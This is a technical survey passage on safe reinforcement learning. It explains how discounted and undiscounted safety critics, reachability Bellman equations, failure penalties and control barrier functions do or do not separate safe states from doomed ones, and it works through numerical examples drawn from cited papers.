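| Failure probability | $V(s) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ | The minimal risk |
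| Worst margin, no randomness | $V(s) = \min\{g(s),\, \max_a V(s')\}$ | The smallest margin the agent will ever have |
| Binary, no randomness | $V(s) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\min_a V(s')$, with values 0 and 1 only | 0 if the agent can avoid failure forever, otherwise 1 |

Suppose a car stays parked 5 metres from a wall. Its next state is the same as its current one, so the probability equation becomes $V = V$, which every number satisfies. The margin equation becomes $V = \min\{5, V\}$, which holds for any $V$ up to 5. The correct values are 0 for the probability and 5 for the margin, but 0.7 also solves the first equation and −3 also solves the second.

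A margin critic can satisfy its equation and still be wrong in every state. For example, if no margin is ever below −1, a critic that outputs −5 everywhere solves the equation, and a filter that relied on it would treat every state as unsafe. The backward recursion of reachability analysis avoids such solutions by starting from $V = g$. But a neural network starts from arbitrary values and makes errors during training, and the undiscounted update may never correct an estimate that has become too low.

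### How a discount factor leaves only one solution

Let $T$ be the update that replaces a critic's values with the right-hand side of its equation. $T$ is a contraction if there is a number $\beta < 1$ such that, for any two critics $V$ and $W$,

$$\|TV - TW\| \le \beta\,\|V - W\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference in any state. A solution of the equation is a fixed point, meaning a critic that $T$ leaves unchanged. A contraction cannot have two of them, because the distance between them would have to be at most $\beta$ times itself. Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that, for bounded critics, a fixed point exists and repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

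Taking a minimum, a maximum or an average never increases the largest difference between two critics, but it can leave the difference unchanged, as with the parked car. Multiplying the next state's value by $\gamma$ shrinks the difference by that factor at every update. For the failure probability, this gives the discounted critic that *MESA* uses. For the margin, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, use

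$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\big\{g(s),\, \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends immediately, in which case only the current margin counts. The paper proves that Q-learning, which updates the critic from one observed transition at a time, converges with probability one for a closely related equation. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, endless exploration, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.

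Fisac and colleagues used their equation to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times the practical limit for grid methods. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) points out that the computation can also start from any function, because the effect of a bad start fades, though it fades slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Reducing the initial error by a factor of 100 can take 44 full updates at $\gamma = 0.9$, about 460 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999.

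### A ledge where every step may be fatal

Suppose an agent walks along an endless ledge and each step is fatal with probability 0.01. It will eventually fall with probability one. The discounted critic instead solves $V = \gamma\,(0.01 + 0.99\,V)$, which gives

$$V = \frac{0.01\,\gamma}{1 - 0.99\,\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | True probability of falling | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|
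| 0.9 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.91 |

The critic has converged in all three rows. Its output is the probability that the agent falls before the episode ends, if the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, such an episode lasts about ten steps on average. A filter that allows risks of up to 0.1 would let the agent onto the ledge. The designer would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.9999 to bring the output within 0.01 of the true probability of falling.

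*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) applies the same kind of discount to the probability of staying safe forever, because the undiscounted equation generally does not give a contraction. On the ledge, a discounted survival probability of this kind is 0.917 at $\gamma = 0.9$, although the true probability is 0.

Discounting can only lower a failure probability, so the critic converges to a value at or below the minimal risk. A designer therefore cannot use that value as the upper bound $\beta$ that a risk budget needs. In a finite model, however, the exact discounted value is still zero only where the minimal risk is zero.

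### A countdown to failure

The discounted margin can lose even the distinction between safe and doomed. Suppose a system has a margin of +1 until it fails, unavoidably, $k$ steps from now, and that its margin is −1 from then on. The correct value is −1 throughout the countdown. The equation of Fisac and colleagues gives $V_0 = -1$ at the failure and $V_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}$ before it, so

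$$V_k = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is −0.06 six steps before the failure and +0.04 seven steps before it. A filter that accepts positive values would wrongly treat every state seven or more steps before this failure as safe. These errors start at 69 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and at 693 steps for $\gamma = 0.999$.

The sign of the value also depends on the scale of the margin. If the system has 10 metres of clearance until the crash and then overlaps the obstacle by 0.1 metres, the value $k$ steps before the crash is $10 - 10.1\,\gamma^k$. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive one step before the crash.

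When nothing is random, the exact discounted critic errs only in this direction, because the current margin is never lower than the worst future margin and mixing it in can only raise the value. Designers can compensate by accepting only states whose value is above a positive threshold. In the ±1 countdown with $\gamma = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.9 delays the first error from 7 steps to 29, but the filter then also rejects some safe states, such as one with a constant margin of 0.5.

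As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value converges to the correct one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) proves this for its own version of the equation, then assumes that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for the two values to be equal. How close $\gamma$ must be depends on the system. If failure can become unavoidable up to 100 steps before it happens, and the margins are +1 and −1, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.9931. Without such a limit on the number of steps, every $\gamma$ below 1 mislabels some states.

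Random transitions add an error that remains even in the limit. Rao and colleagues use a version of the equation that averages the value over possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a permanent margin of +1 with probability 0.9 and to a margin of −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.8, so the critic labels the action safe even though it fails one time in ten.

### Longer look-ahead and known safe destinations

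With Fisac and colleagues' equation, a higher $\gamma$ makes the critic more accurate but slows its convergence. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls accuracy and convergence speed separately. Its critic evaluates a fixed policy. Each update covers a random number of steps $n$, continuing after each step with probability $\lambda$, and takes the worst margin observed over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, the update also includes the critic's estimate for the last state reached. Otherwise, it ignores whatever happens later.

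The update is a contraction whenever $\delta < 1$, and its fixed point approaches the correct value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The contraction factor is the average of $\delta^n$, which is 0.16 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.95$, so three full updates reduce the initial error more than 100-fold. In the ±1 countdown, this critic makes its first error at 90 steps, compared with 69 for the discounted critic at $\gamma = 0.99$. However, each update needs a stretch of recorded behaviour that averages 100 steps, while the discounted critic can learn from single transitions. In tests on simulated and real humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues found the boundary of the safe set more accurately with this update than with one-step updates.

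Discounting can also make a critic too cautious instead of too optimistic. The equation of Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues describes an agent that must reach a target without failing first. An attempt counts as unsuccessful if the random episode ends before the agent arrives. With margins of ±1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic rejects states that are seven or more steps from the target, even if the path there is safe. For every $\gamma$ below 1, the agent can safely reach the target from every state the exact critic accepts. The accepted set grows with $\gamma$ and approaches the correct one under mild conditions. If the target is a place where the agent is safe forever, such as a parking space, the critic certifies permanent safety, but it misses states from which the agent could stay safe but never reach the target.

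*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) also trains a critic for safe arrival, with a small certified region around an equilibrium as the target. The method uses the critic to learn a fast backup policy, then certifies actions by simulating that policy with known dynamics, much as in model predictive shielding. An error in the critic therefore does not remove the safety guarantee. The resulting controllers kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables safe in all tests.

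### Solving the binary equation without a discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, keep the undiscounted equation and work out what its solutions can look like. They assume deterministic dynamics and finitely many actions, but the states can be continuous. Their critic $b(s,a)$ is 1 if the agent cannot avoid failure after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and otherwise 0:

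$$b(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

One solution has $b = 1$ everywhere, which declares every state unsafe. They call it spurious. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states with at least one action rated 0. They prove that

- the agent never leaves $C$ and never fails if it starts in $C$ and takes only actions rated 0;
- no path leads from a state outside $C$ into $C$.

Both properties follow from the equation. An action is rated 0 only if it starts from a non-failure state and leads to a state that also has an action rated 0, so the agent can keep taking actions rated 0 forever. Any non-failure state with an action leading into $C$ must itself be in $C$, because the equation assigns that action a rating of 0.

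So every solution except the spurious one gives a safe filter, but the filter may be far too cautious. Take the car that is $d$ cells from a wall, moves forward at speed $v$ and changes its speed by at most one per step. Its truly safe states are those with $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. The set

$$d \;\ge\; 10 + \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

also corresponds to a solution, in which the car behaves as if the wall were ten cells closer. A car that can stop before this imaginary wall can stay on its near side, and a car that has passed it cannot reverse. The equation has a solution of this kind for every possible position of the imaginary wall.

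States known to be safe can rule out the wrong solutions. Suppose the designer labels a car parked at the wall, with $d = 0$ and $v = 0$, as safe. Every car that can stop in time can reach that state by creeping forward. Since no path may lead into $C$ from outside, $C$ must contain the states of all these cars, so only the correct solution remains. One labelled state is enough here, but a system may need more if the agent cannot travel between its safe regions.

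Castellano and colleagues train a neural network as a classifier. They collect runs using actions the network currently classifies as safe, compute new labels from the equation, and retrain until the network's predictions match all the labels. They keep the known safe examples in the training set throughout, which in their experience helps prevent the network from collapsing into the spurious solution. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum, their critic did better than Fisac and colleagues' critic. The theorem requires the equation to hold for every state and action, but the algorithm can check it only on recorded transitions.

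### Discounts that preserve the sign

The discounted margin fails in the countdown because it averages positive margins before the failure with the negative margin at the failure. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount each margin separately and then take the worst result. They work in continuous time, but the equivalent equation for discrete steps is

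$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\; \gamma \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign, so $V$ is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. In the countdown, $V_k = -\gamma^k$, which is negative for every $k$.

The proofs assume deterministic dynamics that do not change over time, a compact (closed and bounded) set of controls, and a bounded margin. The dynamics must vary continuously with the control. Both the dynamics and the margin must also be Lipschitz continuous in the state, which limits how fast they can change as the state changes. Under these assumptions, El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with factor $e^{-\lambda\sigma}$, where $\lambda$ here is the discount rate and $\sigma$ is the length of a step. Its unique fixed point is the discounted value function of reachability analysis. They tested the method on a simulated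 car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The learned boundary closely matched the one a standard solver computed without discounting.

This method needs very accurate values. Over an unlimited run, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, because the discounted margins shrink towards 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that will fail in 66 steps has a value of about −0.00096, so a filter that ignored differences below 0.001 would treat it as safe. The filter would still detect failures much further ahead than the seven steps of the discounted margin. However, the exact theorem no longer applies once the values contain errors. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the updates still converge when a neural network fits the values.

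*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) preserves the sign by using a cost that is nonzero only while the system is inside the failure set. All the discount weights are positive, so the total is zero if the system stays out and nonzero if it spends any time inside. The paper makes similar assumptions, namely that the control set is compact, the dynamics are deterministic, and both the dynamics and the costs are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. The same precision problem arises because a failure far in the future adds almost nothing to the total.

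### A contraction from dividing up time

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction with no discount at all. They fix a time horizon, divide it into slices of length $\Delta_t$ and work backwards from the end. The values $V_{\text{next}}$ of the following slice are already known, and the current slice $W$ solves

$$W(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{next}}(x) + \beta \max_u W(x_u) \Big\}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \Delta_s}.$$

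Here $x_u$ is the state after applying control $u$ for a short time $\Delta_s$. Because $V_{\text{next}}$ is fixed, errors carry over only through the term with $W$, and $\beta$ shrinks them. If $\Delta_t = \Delta_s$, every update at least halves the error.

The weights act like a random clock in which time advances by one slice with probability $1-\beta$ and the state moves with probability $\beta$. On average, the total time for which the state moves equals the time elapsed. Over a horizon of 1 second with steps of 0.01 seconds, this total has a standard deviation of about 0.14 seconds, which shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. Lee and colleagues prove that the computed values converge to the undiscounted ones as both step lengths go to zero. They assume known, deterministic dynamics without disturbances, a compact control set, and bounded, Lipschitz continuous dynamics and margins.

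Their result covers only the chosen horizon, so a system that the critic labels safe for 1 second may already be bound to fail after 1.5 seconds. They tested the method on systems with up to 40 state variables, where it was competitive with other neural solvers and less sensitive to the learning rate.

### Learning the safe set round by round

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the elimination procedure behind the classical shield. The procedure starts with the set $K_0$ of non-failure states. After $k$ rounds, it leaves the set $K_k$ of states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding failure for $k$ more steps. A network that learns these sets only has to output yes or no for whether a state belongs to each set, so its targets do not shrink as the horizon grows.

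Wang and Zhang's first theorem covers continuous states, where the procedure may never end but the sets still shrink towards the maximal safe set. The theorem allows random transitions and has three conditions:

- $K_0$ is closed, so it includes its own boundary.
- The set of actions is compact.
- The distribution of the next state changes continuously with the state and the action.

A simple example shows why compactness matters. Suppose the agent must choose a whole number $n$ and fails $n$ steps later. For any $k$ it can choose a number larger than $k$, so no round removes the starting state, even though every choice ends in failure. This cannot happen with compact actions and continuous transitions, because the sets of actions that are good for $k$ steps are then compact and each contains the next, so at least one action belongs to all of them.

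The second theorem is about learning the sets from a fixed log of past behaviour. It adds the assumption that transitions are deterministic, along with a condition on data coverage. Let $C$ be a set of non-failure states, and suppose that in every state of $C$, the policy that produced the log had a probability of at least $\alpha > 0$ of choosing an action that kept the system in $C$. In each round, a network estimates the probability that the logged policy's action leads safely into the current set, and the algorithm keeps a state if the estimate is at least $p_{\min}$. If the estimates are never more than $\varepsilon_-$ too low or $\varepsilon_+$ too high, and

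$$\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le \alpha - \varepsilon_-,$$

then the learned set contains $C$ and lies inside $K_k$ after every round. A state with no safe continuation has a true probability of 0, so its estimate is at most $\varepsilon_+$ and the algorithm removes it. A state in $C$ has an estimate of at least $\alpha - \varepsilon_-$, so it stays. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_- = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_+ = 0.02$, any threshold above 0.02 and up to 0.04 works. With $\alpha = 0.03$, no threshold does.

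If the coverage condition holds for the maximal safe set itself, the learned sets converge to that set. This condition is hard to meet when actions are continuous. At the edge of a car's safe set, only full braking avoids the wall, and a driver whose braking force varies continuously has zero probability of applying exactly that force. The condition can still hold for a smaller set, such as the states from which 90% of full braking is enough. If the logged driver brakes at least that hard 5% of the time in every such state, $\alpha$ is 0.05.

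Deterministic transitions are also essential. If a state's only action leads back into the current set 90% of the time and to failure otherwise, the state's estimate is about 0.9, so the algorithm keeps it even though the definition of $K_1$ excludes it.

In practice the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, once the share of accepted states levels off, so the final set may still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable over a longer horizon. Wang and Zhang checked the learned sets for a simulated car against an independent reachability computation and found them accurate. In tests on 17 robot-control and driving tasks, the method met the limit on average cost in every task and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

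## Can an ordinary value function separate safe actions from unsafe ones?

The critics in the previous section learn from failure signals alone, so an agent that uses one needs a second critic for its task. Many engineers instead train a single value function and subtract a large penalty from the reward when the agent fails. If the penalty is large enough, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one, so a filter can separate them by value. The size needed depends on how long an agent can keep collecting reward once it can no longer avoid failure.

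### The simplest case

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, nothing is random, and failure incurs a penalty of $p$ and ends the episode. Suppose also an agent in a doomed state fails within $T$ steps, whatever it does.

From a safe state the agent can avoid failure forever and never pay the penalty, so the optimal value is at least 0. An agent that fails after $k$ steps collects at most 1 per step and then pays $p$:

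$$V \;\le\; 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} - \gamma^k p \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^k p.$$

This bound rises with $k$, because a later failure leaves more time to collect reward and shrinks the discounted penalty. The worst case is therefore $k = T$, and every doomed state has a negative value if

$$p \;>\; \frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T}.$$

| Longest time to failure $T$ | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Penalty needed at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
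|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

Without discounting, the penalty would only have to exceed $T$, the most reward the agent can collect before it fails. Discounting makes the required penalty grow exponentially with $T$, because a penalty $T$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^T$.

A filter that checks actions needs a slightly larger penalty. An unsafe action can earn a reward of 1 before the agent reaches the doomed state, so failure may be $T+1$ steps away. Replacing $T$ with $T+1$ raises the threshold for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 10$ from 18.7 to 21.9. When the penalty is above the threshold, $Q(s,a)$ is at least 0 for every safe action and negative for every unsafe one.

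Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive the same kind of threshold for an agent that receives a penalty of $C$ at every step after failing, equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. They count the steps to failure from the doomed state in their assumption but from the unsafe action in their proof, so their formula also needs one extra step.

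### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for the penalised reward also avoids failure from every safe state and earns the most reward that any safe policy can. Their theorem states that some finite penalty $p^*$ exists such that every $p > p^*$ gives a safe value function. It assumes that

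- the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is bounded and discounted;
- the failure set is closed, and the agent cannot leave it;
- an optimal policy exists for the penalised reward;
- a single number $T$ bounds the time to failure from all doomed states.

The proof compares two worst cases. Let $V_p$ be the optimal value with the penalty and $V$ the best value that a safe policy can achieve. In discrete time, the value function is safe if

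$$r_{\text{unsafe}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{doomed}} V_p \;<\; r_{\text{safe}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{safe}} V,$$

where $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the highest reward for an unsafe action and $r_{\text{safe}}$ the lowest reward for a safe one. If a policy leaves the safe set, take the last moment at which it was still inside and let it act safely from then on. The inequality implies that this change increases its return, so the original policy was not optimal.

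A finite penalty is enough because raising $p$ lowers the left-hand side but not the right. An agent that can no longer avoid failure incurs the penalty within $T$ steps, so each extra unit of penalty lowers its value by at least $\gamma^T$, while a safe policy never incurs it. Once the left-hand side is below the right, a larger penalty only widens the gap. It also does not reduce performance, since the optimal policy never incurs it. In the simplest case, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 22.9 instead of 21.9 because it counts one more reward, for the step in which the agent fails.

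The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from a planet, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When the only reward was for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty worked. A reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect that reward while drifting towards failure. A reward function that subtracted reward for high speed and thrust required a penalty of 136, because it lowered the value of some safe states.

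### A penalty that cancels the discount

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, avoid choosing a fixed penalty by letting it grow with time. They train a separate value function for the filter, whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the distance from the failure set. An agent that fails at time $t$ of an episode pays

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t (1-\gamma)}.$$

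If the agent starts in a doomed state and fails $N$ steps later, discounting by $\gamma^N$ reduces the penalty to exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent has collected at most $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward by then, so the state's value is at most $-\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is negative for every $N$, while safe states have positive values. The penalty is larger still if the agent reaches the doomed state later in the episode.

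The filter therefore uses a threshold of 0. It lets an action through if its $Q$ value is positive and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. In a safe state that highest value is positive, and no unsafe action has a positive value, so the filter always executes a safe action. The published proof includes the claim that the immediate reward of an unsafe action is negative, which is wrong if the next state is doomed but not yet a failure. The conclusion holds anyway, because the calculation above still gives a negative total when started one step earlier.

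Sue and colleagues say they need no bound on the time to failure, but the episode length acts as one. If an episode ends after 200 steps, an agent certain to fail at step 250 never receives the penalty, so its state looks safe. The critic must also take time as an input, because the value of a state depends on it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for failure is 100 at the start of an episode and about 15,200 at step 500.

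The guarantee requires the optimal $Q$ function. For a learned $Q$ function, Sue and colleagues recommend raising the threshold above 0 until the filter is cautious enough. They tested the filter on two simulated systems and on a soft robotic limb that had to stay within a set region.

### Value functions as barrier functions

If a value function separates safe states from doomed ones, subtracting a suitable threshold turns it into a control barrier function. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proves this for deterministic systems in which the agent earns 1 per step until it fails. A safe state then has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a doomed state that can last $k$ steps has the value $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. If no doomed state lasts longer than $H$ steps, a gap of at least $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ separates the two groups. For any threshold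 $R$ inside the gap, $h = V - R$ satisfies the barrier condition, because every safe state has an action that leads to a safe state.

A learned value function also works if its error is below half the gap in every state:

$$|V - V^*| < \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{\gamma^H}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, values run from 0 to 100, and the tolerated error is 45 for $H = 10$, 18 for $H = 100$ and 0.33 for $H = 500$. With errors of this size, the filter must also let $h$ shrink faster at each step, because the errors can make a move between two equally safe states look like a loss of margin.

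Even a generous tolerance is hard to meet in every state. Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and measured the share of sampled states in which the barrier conditions held. A standard network scored 493 out of 500 but satisfied the conditions in only 48% of states. The mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, the usual measure of training progress, was also an unreliable guide to whether the conditions held. One network with a mismatch of 0.96 satisfied them in 60% of states, while another with a mismatch of 2.09 did so in 75%. The best results came from limiting the network's output to the possible range of values and training it directly on failure states, which the agent rarely visits.

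A function of both state and action can be used to check an action without the model needed to evaluate $h$ at the next state. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn such a function, aiming for the maximal safe set. In the case study, this gave a larger safe set than learning from an expert controller, and discounting hardly changed the boundary.

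With random disturbances, a barrier of this kind guarantees safety only with a probability that shrinks over time. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) uses the barrier $h = \xi - V$, where $V$ is the expected discounted cost of unsafe states and $\xi$ is a threshold. Its barrier condition replaces the average of $h$ at the next state with an exponential average, which gives bad outcomes more weight as a parameter $\beta$ grows. If the condition holds with a margin $\epsilon$ throughout the set where $h \ge 0$, the probability of staying safe for $K$ steps is at least $(1-e^{-\beta\epsilon})^K$, and slightly more if the system starts well inside the set. With $\beta\epsilon = 7$, this lower bound is 91% over 100 steps and 40% over 1,000.

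### Reading a value as a time to failure

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, convert a value into a number of steps. Their filter earns 1 for every step on which it keeps the agent safe and pays $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it fails. It learns inside a model of the environment, and leaving the region where the model is reliable also counts as failure. A run that fails after $T_F$ steps has a return of

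$$\frac{1-\gamma^{T_F}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^{T_F}}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-2\gamma^{T_F}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Solving for $T_F$ gives the time to failure exactly when nothing is random. With randomness, Jensen's inequality turns the result into a lower bound on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \;\ge\; \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1 - (1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of 0 means an average of at least 69 steps before failure, and a value of 90 means at least 298. The formula for the simplest case also gives 69, since with a penalty of 100, doomed states have negative values only if they fail in fewer than 69 steps. A filter with a threshold of 0 would therefore accept a state from which failure is certain in 80 steps.

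Early failures can be common even when the average time to failure is long. If half of all runs fail at once and the rest never fail, the average time to failure is infinite and the value is exactly 0. The value does bound the probability of early failure. The average of $\gamma^{T_F}$ is $m = (1-(1-\gamma)Q)/2$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most $m/\gamma^n$. For a value of 90, the probability of failing within 50 steps is at most 8.3%.

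Both bounds require the true value under the filter, and they are only as accurate for the environment as the learned model is. Eisele and colleagues tested their method on a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, and recorded at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with the methods they compared it to.

### Small random risks

Suppose the agent on the endless ledge, where each step is fatal with probability 0.01, also earns 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is

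$$V = \frac{1 - 0.009\,p}{1 - 0.891}.$$

A penalty of 30 would be enough for deterministic failures up to ten steps away, but here it gives a value of 6.7, and the value becomes negative only when the penalty $p$ exceeds 111. If each step is fatal with probability 0.001, the penalty must exceed 1,111. The required penalty keeps growing as the risk shrinks, so no finite penalty works for every risk. But when some risk is unavoidable, a very large penalty can make every value negative, and the filter then rejects every action.

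Penalties also cannot enforce a limit on risk other than zero. In a simplified version of an example by Massiani and colleagues, an agent chooses once between a safe action with reward 0 and a fatal action with reward 1 and penalty $p$. Its probability of failure must be at most 0.1, so the best policy takes the fatal action 10% of the time. But an agent that maximizes reward minus penalty always takes the fatal action if $p$ is below 1 and never takes it if $p$ is above 1. If $p$ is exactly 1, all mixtures of the two actions have the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose the 10% mixture over any other.

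Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for something weaker, namely a penalty that makes the agent minimise its failure probability. They consider tasks without discounting that always end. Let $D$ be the longest expected time to the end from any state, and suppose that any two policies differ in failure probability by at least $C$ in some state. Compared with an unsafe policy, the safest one loses at most $D(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ in reward, but in some state its failure probability is lower by at least $C$. It therefore comes out ahead in that state if

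$$p \;>\; \frac{D\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{C}.$$

If $D$ is 20 and rewards range from −1 to 0, the penalty must exceed 20 when $C = 1$ and 2,000 when $C = 0.01$. The required penalty grows without limit as the agent's choices make less difference to its chance of failing.

### Failures that can take arbitrarily long

Suppose a robot has leaned past the point from which it can recover. Its excess lean grows by 10% per step, and it falls when the excess reaches 1. An excess of 0.001 takes 73 steps to reach 1, and smaller excesses take longer, so no finite $T$ covers all doomed states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of $p = 20$, the formula guarantees a negative value only for an excess of at least 0.39. Raising the penalty to 20,000 lowers that limit to about 0.001, but any finite penalty leaves some doomed states below the limit.

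This problem affects many standard models. Massiani and colleagues note that, in continuous time, their bound on the time to failure conflicts with the common assumption of Lipschitz dynamics, but they argue that the bound is still realistic for many machines. A common model of walking predicts falls that take infinitely many steps, but studies of people and robots suggest that a walker who can avoid falling can also stop within two steps.

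### Unfinished learning and very large penalties

Early in training, the sign of a value is not a reliable test of safety. Values that start at 0 do not yet include distant failures, as in value iteration for the minimal risk, so a doomed state still looks safe if the agent can survive for a long time from it. Even at the end of training, small errors in the values can cause states to be misclassified. In the satellite example with a penalty of 136, only thresholds between −4.54 and −4.53 separated the safe states from the doomed ones.

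Errors that only make values too low cannot let an unsafe action through. Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and they compute values as if the worst of these always occurred. If the set always contains the true next state, the computed value never exceeds the true value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a nonnegative computed value proves that an action is safe. But in their experiments they averaged over several models because this worked better, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they tested.

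A larger penalty widens the gap between the values of safe and unsafe actions, but also the range of values that the network must fit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 10$, the guaranteed gap is 2.6 for a penalty of 30 and 24.5 for a penalty of 100. The guaranteed gap is always less than a fraction $\gamma^{T+1}$ of the penalty. This fraction is 31% for $T = 10$ and 0.5% for $T = 50$. If a network's errors grow in proportion to the range of its outputs, increasing the penalty cannot compensate for a long time to failure. For $T = 50$, increasing $\gamma$ to 0.99 raises the fraction to 60% but slows learning.

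Algorithms such as soft actor-critic also reward the agent for acting randomly, with a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, because the policy gives every action a positive probability. A large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, and above some finite penalty the most likely action is always safe. The penalty has to grow with the temperature because a doomed agent also receives the bonus for randomness. With $n$ actions, this bonus is at most $\alpha \ln n$ per step, so multiplying the thresholds in the table by $1 + \alpha \ln n$ is enough to keep the values of doomed states negative.

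The same paper warns that very large penalties can make training numerically unstable when a network approximates the values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that even without a network, larger penalties slowed learning in a small grid world with lava, while small ones left the agent walking into the lava. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a neural network, because changing the network's values for doomed states also changes its values for safe ones.

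## What do the theorems about learned safety critics prove?

The theorems about ordinary value functions assume that the function is correct or has a known error. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 aim to guarantee that an agent whose critic is learned by trial and error stays within a risk limit while it is still learning its task. Their methods are called SQRL, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) and SAILR.

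### Masking actions above a risk threshold

*Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, presents SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". The agent first practises in an environment where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and trains a critic $Q$ that estimates the discounted probability of failure. It then learns a new task, and a mask removes every action whose estimated risk is not below a threshold $\epsilon$:

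$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a) < \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The analysis rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic gives the exact discounted failure probability for every state and action that the agent experiences.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failure state, it does so with probability greater than $\epsilon$.
3. The practice data cover every state and action that occur in the new task.
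4. In every non-failure state, some action has a positive probability of leading to another non-failure state.

The lemma states that a masked policy has a discounted failure probability of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem states that this limit holds throughout training on the new task, because every policy the agent has while learning takes only actions the mask allows. Srinivasan and colleagues note that they make these assumptions only in the analysis, not in their experiments.

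Nearly everything depends on the exact critic. If $Q$ is exact for the masked policy itself, the lemma takes one line, because the policy's risk is an average of ratings that are all below $\epsilon$:

$$V^{\bar\pi}(s) = \sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a) < \epsilon.$$

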